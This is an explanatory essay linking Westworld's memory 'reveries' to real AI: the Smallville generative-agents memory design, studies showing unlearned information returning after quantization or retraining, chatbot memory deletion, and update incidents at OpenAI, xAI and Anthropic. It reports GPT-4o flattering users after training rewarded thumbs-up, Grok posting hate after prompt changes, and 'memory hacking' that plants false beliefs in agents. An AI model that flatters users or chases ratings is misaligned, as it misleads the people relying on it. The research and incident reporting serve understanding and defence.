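The finale shows that the reveries were a small improvement with unforeseen effects only from the staff's point of view. Ford knew what had followed the earlier version, which Arnold had created as part of his attempt to make Dolores conscious. A viewer who had seen only the first episode could still reasonably think that nobody foresaw the effects.

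Some events in the story, including Pickett's seizure, are still likely accidents. Theresa would still be right to want a rollback, whether the update's author was careless or malicious. But the author's intent matters for the investigation afterwards. After an honest mistake, the author is usually the best person to ask for help, and in the park, Ford questions Peter himself and everyone else listens to Ford's explanation.

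The company had also removed Arnold from its official history, so a programmer who wondered about the reveries presumably couldn't have looked up the most useful precedent, which was what happened the last time a host had them.

In WBUR's 2018 interview *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI*, Joy called the show a cautionary tale about hubris and about people's belief that they can always control what they create. Nolan called it a parable and said he didn't expect AI to develop this way. Joy's description fits the board better than it fits Ford, because on the day of the party Hale assures Sizemore that everything is under control, while Ford is preparing to give his control away.

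## Who has applied the reveries to real software and AI?

People have used the reveries as a warning about updates, as a model for machine memory, and as a loose cultural reference. The fullest warnings are Copeland's and Wright's essays for software teams, neither of which is about AI models. The claim that someone has based a real machine memory on the reveries depends on one remark by Jonathan Nolan in 2025. Most of the other uses are loose and tend to be about the hosts in general.

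### Was the show realistic?

When the first season ended, journalists asked whether anyone could build a host. For Nautilus' *Westworld Is Strikingly Real* (2016), Cody Delistraty put the question to Simon Stringer, who directed a centre for theoretical neuroscience and AI at Oxford. Stringer thought nobody would manage it within a century, but with enough funding he expected progress towards consciousness within twenty years, in systems somewhere between a mouse and a rat.

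Stringer chose rats because of old maze experiments. If an experimenter blocks the path a rat usually takes, the rat tries the next best route to the food, which suggests that it has learned the maze's layout. He expected memory and this kind of flexibility to play a key role in conscious machines. These are quite similar to Arnold's first two steps, memory and improvisation.

Delistraty also asked whether engineers could set strict limits on an AI while letting it access memories and modify its own programming. This is the closest the interview comes to the reveries, which give hosts access to memories but don't let them modify their programming. Stringer found it difficult to say how much control people would have. He expected conscious machines to be autonomous and unpredictable, but he said no system in 2016 posed that sort of threat, because none even began to understand its world.

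He was less accurate about chatbots. He called it "a dead end" to try to build one that could pass for human in conversation (the Turing test). Just over six years later, researchers used a chatbot to run the real project that most resembles the hosts.

Hsu (2017), in *No 'Westworld' Can Contain the Real Rise of AI*, considered the show escapist because its dangerous machines stay inside a park and the visitors go home by train. Real AI was already spreading through jobs and whole economies, much as the railways had spread through the American West, without rebellious robots. Neither Hsu nor Stringer treated the trouble in the park as a story about a software release.

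### Generative agents and reverie.py

In April 2023, a team from Stanford and Google released a simulation of a small town called Smallville. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the town's 25 characters, whose words and actions ChatGPT generates. The program that runs the simulation is called reverie.py, and the web address of the public demo also contained the word "reverie".

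Each character, or agent, starts with a paragraph about its job and the people it knows. The agents then get up, go to work and chat with each other. Joon Sung Park, who led the project, was careful about such verbs. In PC Gamer's *The lead researcher behind those Sims-like 'generative agents'*, he said that an agent plans only in the sense that Mickey Mouse plans a tea party. The word "remember" has the same limited sense here.

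The main technical problem was that a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Park estimated that ChatGPT couldn't process more than about an hour of an agent's observations. The team therefore had to store an agent's past elsewhere and give the model only the parts it needed.

The storage, called the memory stream, is a plain-English list of everything the agent has observed, including many dull entries such as "The refrigerator is empty". Each entry includes the times when the system created it and last retrieved it.

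To decide what the model sees, the system gives every memory three scores:

- **Recency** starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the last retrieval, so it halves in a little under six days.
- **Importance** is a rating that the language model gives the memory when it is new, from 1 for something like brushing teeth to 10 for something like a break-up.
- **Relevance** measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The system turns both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them. A higher cosine means a closer match.

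The system rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The highest-scoring memories go into the text the model reads, as many as fit. The rescaling makes recency matter more than it would with the slow decay alone. After two days, an untouched memory still has a raw recency score of about 0.79, but the rescaling changes that score to 0 if it is the lowest in the list.

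If Maeve ran on this system, her memory of the old attack on her daughter would score 0 for recency but probably 1 for importance. If the Man in Black walked into the saloon, the memory might also score close to 1 for relevance, for a total of about 2. Small talk from that morning would score 1 for recency and very little for the other two, so the system would retrieve the attack instead. Retrieving it would also make it count as recent, so it would come back more easily the next time.

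The last part, reflection, starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The system gives the model the agent's 100 latest memories and prompts it for questions they could answer. The system then retrieves memories relevant to each question and prompts the model for insights, with citations to the memories that support them. The insights go into the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them.

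Park and colleagues illustrate this with Klaus, a student. They ask him which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflection, he picks Wolfgang, a neighbour he keeps passing in the dormitory. With reflection, he picks Maria, because the system has worked out that they both care about research.

### How close is this to the reveries?

| | Reveries | Generative agents |
|---|---|---|
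| What the system keeps | Whole scenes, apparently in full detail | Sentences about what the agent observed |
| Why a memory is out of reach | Staff purged it | Its score is too low |
| What brings it back | A gesture tied to it, and perhaps a phrase or a place | A high enough score |
| What it affects first | A small movement | What the agent says and plans |
| Drawing conclusions from memories | Not part of the update, as Bernard explains it | Built in, as reflection |

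In both cases, the old records survive but can affect behaviour only after something selects them. The low-ranking memories in Smallville are also a bit like the hosts' purged ones because they don't fade. A stored sentence keeps the same wording however long it goes without being retrieved.

The park's staff want hosts to forget, but in Smallville forgetting was a limitation of the language model that the researchers were trying to get around.

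Reflection also goes further than anything Bernard describes, because Park's team deliberately built in a way for an agent to learn from its memories. After enough evenings at the ranch, a host with this kind of reflection would draw conclusions from all its statements about bandits, without needing to find old drawings under a floorboard.

Memory did make the agents more convincing. The team had 100 people rank answers to interview questions by how believable they were, then converted the rankings into chess-style ratings. The full system scored 29.9, while a version with no memory, planning or reflection scored 21.2. Restoring only the memory of observations raised the score to 25.6, about half of the total gain. This gives some support to Bernard's view that small details tied to a past make a host seem real, although he was talking about gestures.

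People hired online to watch an agent's life and answer in its voice scored 23.0, also below the full system. The team included them as a basic comparison and didn't present their answers as the best humans could do.

### What memory did to the town

The team gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party. By the end of two game days, 12 other agents had heard about it, and five came. News of another agent's plan to run for mayor reached seven others. Park says in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) that the researchers designed nothing at the level of the society. Information spread because agents remembered conversations and repeated them. Peter's line from *Romeo and Juliet* got from Dolores to Maeve in the same way.

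Park told PC Gamer that he hadn't expected Maria to invite Klaus, her crush, to the party. (In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a later podcast, he tells it the other way round, with Klaus asking out his crush.)

Some of the surprises were less welcome. As agents learned about more places to eat, several started having lunch at the bar, which the designers had meant for the evenings. Tom was sure that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but wasn't sure that there was a party, because the system had retrieved his memory of planning the discussion but not his memory of hearing about the party.

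Isabella also drifted from her character. Other agents suggested many events for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely said no. Later she said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's training had made the agents too cooperative.

This happened even though the design includes a way to keep a character consistent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a course text that still teaches the memory stream, retrieval and reflection, adds that every prompt includes a short description of the agent's personality. Isabella's memories filled up with other people's ideas while her description stayed the same.

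### Did the name come from Westworld?

Park and colleagues don't credit *Westworld* in their references or acknowledgements. They compare Smallville to *The Sims*, a video game about running the lives of simulated people, and the agents to Disney characters. Stanford's article also makes the comparison to *The Sims*.

Park told PC Gamer that the team had found no academic literature on some of the ethical risks, so they looked at how science fiction films had handled them. On the Sequoia podcast, he called himself "quite inspired by science fiction". He didn't name a specific work in either interview.

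The team may well have had *Westworld* in mind, but the name doesn't prove it, because "reverie" is an ordinary word for a daydream. The software also has an "inner voice" that resembles the voice Arnold gave the hosts. A user who wants to give an agent an order presents it as the agent's inner voice, because the agent is then more likely to obey. When a user told John in this way to run for mayor, he decided to run and told his wife and son. But "inner voice" is a common phrase, and a programmer who had never seen the show could sensibly have chosen either term.

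The comparison to Westworld that people remember came from outside the team. In Fox News' *Stanford researchers create ‘mini-Westworld’ simulation with AI characters*, Peter Huang, founder of the AI newsletter The Neuron, calls the town "basically, a mini-Westworld". VICE also reported that a popular AI observer had likened it to an early version of the park. Huang based his comparison on the characters' personalities, plans and memories, and on the researchers' use of interviews to test them. He didn't mention the reveries, which would have made the comparison closer because, unlike the agents, an ordinary host forgets everything overnight.

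The interviews in Smallville were also better than the park's. Stubbs believed Dolores without checking, but when a Smallville agent said it knew about the party, the researchers looked in its memory stream for the conversation where it had heard about it.

### What Nolan said in 2025

The strongest claim that the reveries have influenced real AI appears in Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025). Nolan said he had spoken directly with people in the field "who are basing some of their ideas on the reveries". He added, "I'm not sure whether to react with alarm or feel flattered."

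Nolan didn't name a laboratory, a person or a technique. Semafor's article states that some AI labs have based new techniques on the reveries, which goes further than the quotation. Nolan spoke of ideas, which could mean anything from a working system to an informal conversation. People who meet a famous director may also exaggerate his work's influence on theirs.

Still, Nolan has probably heard people who work in AI bring up the reveries. In WIRED's *Big Intv* (2026), he recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI hosted the first showing of the pilot at the investor Yuri Milner's house, with people from Altman's start-up programme in the audience. Nolan says he became close to some of the people leading AI development and still joins their private discussions.

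The timing is also plausible, because AI companies were working hard on memory by 2025. Some of their later features sound as if they could have come from the show. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an AI agent's past sessions, looks for patterns and tidies up its memories. But as with reverie.py, a name taken from sleep is weak evidence of where an idea came from. The feature came out a year after Nolan's remark, and nothing public connects the two.

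The influence of real AI work on Westworld is easier to establish, because Nolan described it himself. He told WIRED that he had heard stories about the early days of the AI company DeepMind, including its criteria for ending an experiment, and that these "went straight into Westworld". He didn't say where in the show they were used, but one possibility is the park's policy of retiring any host that breaches its limits.

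### Has anyone compared a real AI update to the reveries?

Comparisons between the reveries and real software or AI seem to be rare and informal. No well-known writer appears to have used the reveries to explain a particular AI model's unexpected change after an update.

One of the closest recent examples is a September 2026 blog post. In *bicameral minds*, Salomons (2026) calls the reveries "the programming bug introduced to the code" and says they let the robots daydream memories. "Bug" isn't quite the right word, since he describes them in the same sentence as part of the creator's deliberate attempt to produce consciousness. He doesn't mention a real update. He also warns readers not to treat the show as a prediction of AI sentience or a recipe for it, which is more or less how the people Nolan met had been using it.

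Other references are even looser. E2B's *“Westworld” simulation* lists a programming library for building small worlds with agents, obstacles and things to collect. The library shares the show's name, but according to the listing, it was inspired by Unity, a set of tools for making video games.

A few things have probably kept the comparison from catching on. Many viewers remember that the robots woke up, but not that somebody had released an update. People who want to warn about updates can now point to real incidents. The finale also makes the reveries a poor example of an accident, because Ford knew what had happened the last time.

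### Copying the part that went wrong

If Nolan's account is right, some people in AI borrowed the reveries, the feature that started the machines' takeover of the park. They didn't borrow the park's safeguards, though few of those were worth copying.

The reveries were a disaster for Delos, but they did let hosts remember, as Arnold and Ford wanted. Someone who wants an AI to learn from experience has a similar goal. Park and colleagues also warn that memory brings its own risks, such as "memory hacking", in which a carefully written conversation convinces an agent that something happened when it didn't.

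In the nearest thing so far to a trial of hosts who remember everything, the agents held a party and took some long lunches. This is weak evidence about whether memory leads to revolt, because the trial lasted two game days and nobody shot the agents as guests shoot the hosts. The agents also ran on a model that its makers had trained to be pleasant. Park told PC Gamer that this made them less believable, since real people argue. A more lifelike town would need a model that could produce hostile behaviour, and he thought it was an open question whether anyone should build one.

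## Can information removed from a real AI model return?

The agents in Smallville kept their memories in a list outside the language model, and chatbots with a memory feature work similarly. A fact someone wants removed can therefore be in any of three places. It can be in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine which words the model produces. It can be in the current conversation, the text the model is working from. Or it can be in stored records, such as notes and past chats, which the product's software copies into the conversation when they seem relevant.

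Information removed from a model's training data can still reach the model in other ways. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents on potentially dangerous biology out of their training data, then trained several models from scratch. The models learned little about the subject, but they could still use the information when it appeared in the conversation, for instance in search results.

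The hosts' purged memories stay inside the host, so the weights are the first place to look for a parallel.

### Suppressing and deleting

A person may ask a company to remove private details under European data protection law, or a publisher may object to the use of its books. The surest way to remove the material is to train a new model without it, but this is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model.

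The developer first collects a forget set, the texts to remove, and a retain set, a sample of what the model should keep. Training normally adjusts the weights to make a text more probable. A basic unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the reverse on the forget set. Used alone it tends to ruin the model, so most methods minimise a sum:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is high when the model reproduces the forget set, and the retain loss is high when it does badly on the retain set. λ sets the balance between the two losses.

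If the model then stops producing the text, the training may have removed the information from the weights, or it may have left the information there and only kept it from reaching the output. You can't tell which happened by asking the model ordinary questions.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues found a way to tell whether information had been removed from small models or only suppressed. They trained one model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two behaved almost identically. When they next trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which had started from random weights with no knowledge of Korean and copied the same outputs,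 learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

The park's interviews have the same weakness, because a host who gives the right answers counts as healthy.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for removing a precisely specified set of data so that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. Training a model to refuse questions about a topic would then count as suppression. The rule is sensible, but Lee's experiment suggests that the two models have to be compared on more than their outputs, since the bilingual model would have passed a test of outputs alone.

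### Compression brings back the text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization, a routine way to compress a model, can undo unlearning. Quantization rounds the model's weights so that each takes up less memory, which lets developers run the model on cheaper hardware.

The team tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With the four that also protected the model's other knowledge, the models kept an average of 21% of what they were supposed to lose. After 4-bit quantization, which leaves only 16 possible values for the weights in a block, they kept an average of 83%.

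The percentages are easy to misread. The underlying scores measure how closely a model's text matches the real text, and a model that never saw an article will still get some of the words right. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model for comparison. These are the scores for continuing a news article word for word:

| Model | Before compression | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 |
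| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Unlearned, with other knowledge protected (four methods) | 0 to 16.6 | 25.0 to 34.1 |

Before compression, all four unlearned models score lower than the model that was never trained on the articles, so on this test they seem to have lost all the information from the articles. After compression, all four score higher than that model, and three come within a point of the compressed original.

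The 83% seems to compare each compressed model with the compressed original, which has also lost some of the text. Averaging the published scores for word-for-word and factual recall in this way gives about 23% before compression and 86% after, close to the paper's figures.

Rounding explains why the text comes back. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200. 4-bit quantization then rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 25, and 8-bit quantization to the nearest multiple of about 1.6. If unlearning moves a weight from 5 to 8, 4-bit rounding turns both numbers into 0, which erases the change, while 8-bit rounding turns them into about 4.7 and 7.8. With 4-bit rounding, a change of 3 makes a weight round to a different multiple only about 12% of the time.

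Unlearning usually makes only small changes, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that in the standard tests, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is at most about a tenth of that in ordinary training. As the rounding explanation predicts, 8-bit compression made little difference to their results. Two 4-bit methods more sophisticated than simple rounding brought back about as much of the removed information as it did.

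Compression also improved the unlearned models' performance on the retain set for the news articles. One model's score rose from 34.2 to 47.7, while the original model's fell from 55.2 to 48.2. This makes sense if rounding gave the unlearned model largely the same weights as the compressed original.

Unlearning by gradient ascent without any protection for other knowledge did survive 4-bit compression, and the model scored zero on the forgotten text. But it also scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep.

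A newer paper, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), reports a rise from about 13% to 54% on the news articles. This doesn't show that the problem has become less severe, because the paper's scores for the older methods are identical to Zhang's. The 54% is lower than Zhang's figure because it compares the word-for-word scores with those of the original model before compression.

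### Methods that resist recovery

Larger changes to the weights might stop removed information from returning, but they can easily damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the model most involved in producing the forget set. This largely prevented the return, though some versions lost other abilities.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to do the unlearning. They then merged the adapter into the model and compressed it. Because the adapter concentrates the change, more of it is large enough to survive rounding. On the Harry Potter books, one method's privacy score after compression improved from −25.68 to −5.86, where zero would mean that the model leaks no more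 about its training data than one that never saw the books.

Wang and colleagues imitate rounding errors during unlearning so that the result depends less on the weights' exact values. With one older method, this lowered the compressed model's word-for-word score on the news articles from 33.8 to 22.2, not far above the 18.5 scored by the model that never saw them. The score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9.

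*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method with an even lower word-for-word score, which rose only from about 1 to 6 after compression. The score for factual questions about the articles rose more, from about 19 to 29. Zhang and colleagues measured a higher score, 36, for a compressed model trained without the articles, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that forgotten facts came back.

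The trade-off between forgetting and usefulness is hard to avoid. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods and found none that combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to 4-bit compression. When they tuned for resistance, the model's accuracy collapsed on the material it should have kept. They designed another method to address this.

Even if unlearning survives compression, the information may not be gone. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied a harder test, further training, to a range of unlearning methods. In one case, unlearning reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 71%, and brief training on the same material brought it back to about 77%. Training on other material also restored some of the lost accuracy, but more slowly. A routine update might therefore bring back forgotten information unintentionally.

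Xu's team sorted the results by whether further training could reverse the forgetting and whether the rest of the model got worse. Permanent forgetting usually came with permanent damage to everything else. In one case, the forgetting seemed both permanent and limited to the intended material.

### What it takes to delete something

More durable methods involve either rebuilding the model or planning for deletion before training starts. Charlotte Hale's proposal to rebuild the hosts from the ground up is similar to the first approach.

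Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted ability in a model, then trained a new model from random weights to copy its outputs, a method called distillation. The new model learned the old one's behaviour but not the suppressed ability. A version that needs less computing power partly scrambles the old model's weights, then repairs them by the same kind of copying. At its strongest setting, it produced a model as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power.

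In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a set of weights before training so that they could delete them later. While they trained a small model on Wikipedia, articles labelled as biology could adjust only those weights, which the researchers then set to zero. The model needed about 92 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million for a model that had gone through a standard unlearning method. The approach still worked when some articles were mislabelled, because the reserved weights tended to absorb their content too. It required about 6% more computing power to reach the same general knowledge.

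Filtering the data before training also works well. O'Brien's models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The filters used less than 1% of the computing power for training. But a company with a finished model would have to train a new one to use this method.

These experiments suggest that real deletion from the weights is possible, at least in fairly small models. Shilov's model had 254 million weights and O'Brien's had 6.9 billion. Deletion with little compute is harder in a finished model that wasn't designed for it, which is what most companies have.

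### Chatbot memory and its copies

Stored records are ordinary text in a database, so a company can delete them without changing the model. Users, however, have difficulty finding all the copies.

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of saved notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in 2025 that also draws on past chats, and introduced a more capable version in 2026. The new version updates old information, so a note that a user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went. A similar process might help the hosts in Westworld, who often mistake an old memory for the present.

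The memory feature doesn't need to change the model's weights. OpenAI explains that details from past conversations may be added to new ones, much like the standing instructions a user can write for ChatGPT. Claude saves notes by topic and can search old chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The user can see these searches in the conversation.

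Deletion works differently for each kind of record. The table combines Anthropic's rules with those in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

| What the user does | What can remain |
|---|---|
| Deletes a ChatGPT chat | A saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT | The original chat, and a log of the memory for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT | The chat, file or email that the information came from |
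| Turns off ChatGPT's memory | Past chats, which may produce new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Deletes a Claude chat | Memories made from it |
| Pauses Claude's memory | All existing memories |

"Don't mention this again" is the closest of these to the park's wipe, because it makes information less likely to come up but leaves the source in place. To remove a fact properly from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, and remove it from any files and connected apps that contain it.

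If somebody deletes only the chat and the fact comes up again later, the likely explanation is a second copy in the saved memories. If an organisation turns off Claude's memory, its members' saved memories remain, but the members can't view or delete them until somebody turns the feature back on.

Chats can also affect the weights of a later model. OpenAI may use conversations and memories from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out. Deleting a stored chat doesn't change the weights of a model that has already trained on it.

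### Deleted chats under a court order

In 2025, a lawsuit forced OpenAI to keep a large collection of deleted chats that ChatGPT couldn't use. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement, and the court wanted to know whether deleted conversations contained evidence. On May 13, a judge ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog).

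OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it explained that a court order now required it to keep them, including those from free and most paid personal accounts. It said it stored them in a separate secure system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The order didn't cover Enterprise and Edu customers.

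OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement the judge approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep much of what it had already saved, with exceptions that included chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, as MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports.

If OpenAI followed these rules, a deleted chat could exist for months without ChatGPT being able to use it. An engineer would have had to connect the archive to the memory feature before the chat could affect an answer. The hosts' purged memories were similarly stored but inaccessible until Ford wrote code that reached them.

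### Where the parallel fails

As in the story, hiding information doesn't delete it. But unlike a host, who stores her own experiences, an ordinary deployed language model doesn't store its conversations in its weights, which stay the same while people use it. Compressing the model therefore can't bring back a past chat unless the company had already used that chat in training. Zhang's experiment recovered text from news articles and Harry Potter.

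Quantization rounds away much of the change that unlearning made, so it is closer to an accidental rollback than to Ford's code, which added a way to reach hidden information.

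## Have small updates changed real AI models in unplanned ways?

Since 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all had to undo changes that seemed minor at the time. A new training signal at OpenAI helped make a chatbot flatter its users. A bug in a time-saving feature at Anthropic made a programming assistant lose track of its own reasoning.

Training changes a model's weights, but a company can also change a chatbot without altering the model. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that its software adds to every conversation, or change the software that selects which earlier messages the model receives. Either change can take minutes and can go wrong.

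### GPT-4o and flattery

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Instead, the model became sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

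Part of the cause was in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight to give each signal.

For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

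A made-up example shows how a small change in weighting could do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the thumbs signal, the totals are:

honest answer = 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.9w

The honest answer scores higher when w is below 0.5. Raising w from 0.45 to 0.55 changes both totals by less than 0.1, but the flattering answer now scores higher, and training reinforces flattery across a great many answers.

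### Why the tests missed it

The update generally did well on OpenAI's tests, including those of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm a malicious user might try to cause, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other people's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

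That last result is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other things, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn thumbs-up. The company had therefore partly trained the model to pass one of its own tests. Flattery is also an unusual fault because it can improve a product's ratings. (Ford's gestures might have done well in an A/B test too, since they make guests fall in love with the hosts.)

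The best warning came from the experienced staff who spend time talking to each new OpenAI model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI had to weigh a few experts' vague unease against good results from its other tests. It released the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

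Staff then watched how people used the new version, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Some users had the flattering model for up to five days, and restoring the old one didn't undo the effects of any advice they had already taken.

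OpenAI reported that users' stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increases flattery. This only weakly supports a comparison with the reveries, because OpenAI changed memory and several other things at once, and its account doesn't separate their effects.

### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which largely lack evidence, in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat gives the example of a question about why business software is hard to replace.

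In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, bypassing the company's review process. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person or publish the wording. Grok posted that a rogue employee was responsible, but a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of who edited its prompt.

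The effect was only partly unplanned. Whoever edited the prompt presumably wanted Grok to say something about South Africa, though probably not to people asking about business software. That makes this case closer to insider sabotage than to a side effect. xAI had already blamed an unauthorized modification for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok failed again by a different route.

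At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to code upstream of Grok added old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and once called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. They blamed three passages, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler, but in a thread that already contains hate speech, telling Grok to reflect the tone is close to telling it to write more hate speech.

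The review xAI promised in May might not have caught this, because a code change introduced the instructions without anyone having to edit the prompt.

Removing the instructions didn't remove what Grok had already posted, just as restoring Maeve's old software couldn't remove her drawings under the floorboard. According to a later xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the meme about MechaHitler. xAI responded by adjusting the prompts again.

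### Claude Code's lost reasoning

In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, began reporting that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the old setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. The company's tests suggested that the new setting would make the model only slightly less intelligent and much faster. Users disagreed, and the company restored the old default on April 7.

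With the March 26 change, Anthropic meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour, so that the session would be quicker and cheaper to resume. The software normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that Claude has a record of why it made its earlier edits. A bug made the software clear the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

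Anthropic's bug purged memories that its staff had meant to keep, unlike the reveries, which let hosts reach memories that the park's staff had meant to purge.

The bug also got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's employees. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the people trying to reproduce it. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

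The last change was an instruction telling Claude Code to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because it was about to launch Claude Opus 4.7, a rather wordy model. Several weeks of testing found no problem. After the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, four days after releasing it.

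A 3% drop on one test is small. The trouble came mostly from the changes overlapping. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline with no single cause. At first, Anthropic couldn't tell the complaints apart from ordinary variation in user feedback.

### Goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. Use of these words grew again with later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced the pattern to an optional personality called Nerdy.

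During training, a reward signal had encouraged the Nerdy personality's playful style. Staff compared answers to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

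Mentions of goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the mentions through training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI thinks reused text made this worse. Developers sometimes train a model on answers that a model has written, and if those answers mention goblins, that training makes goblins more likely to appear again.

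OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5 on data with many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI's staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, the company's programming tool, and added an instruction to suppress it.

Nobody was hurt, but this case has better evidence than the others about how an effect spreads, because OpenAI measured the habit both where it had applied the reward and where it hadn't.

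### Insecure code and harmful answers

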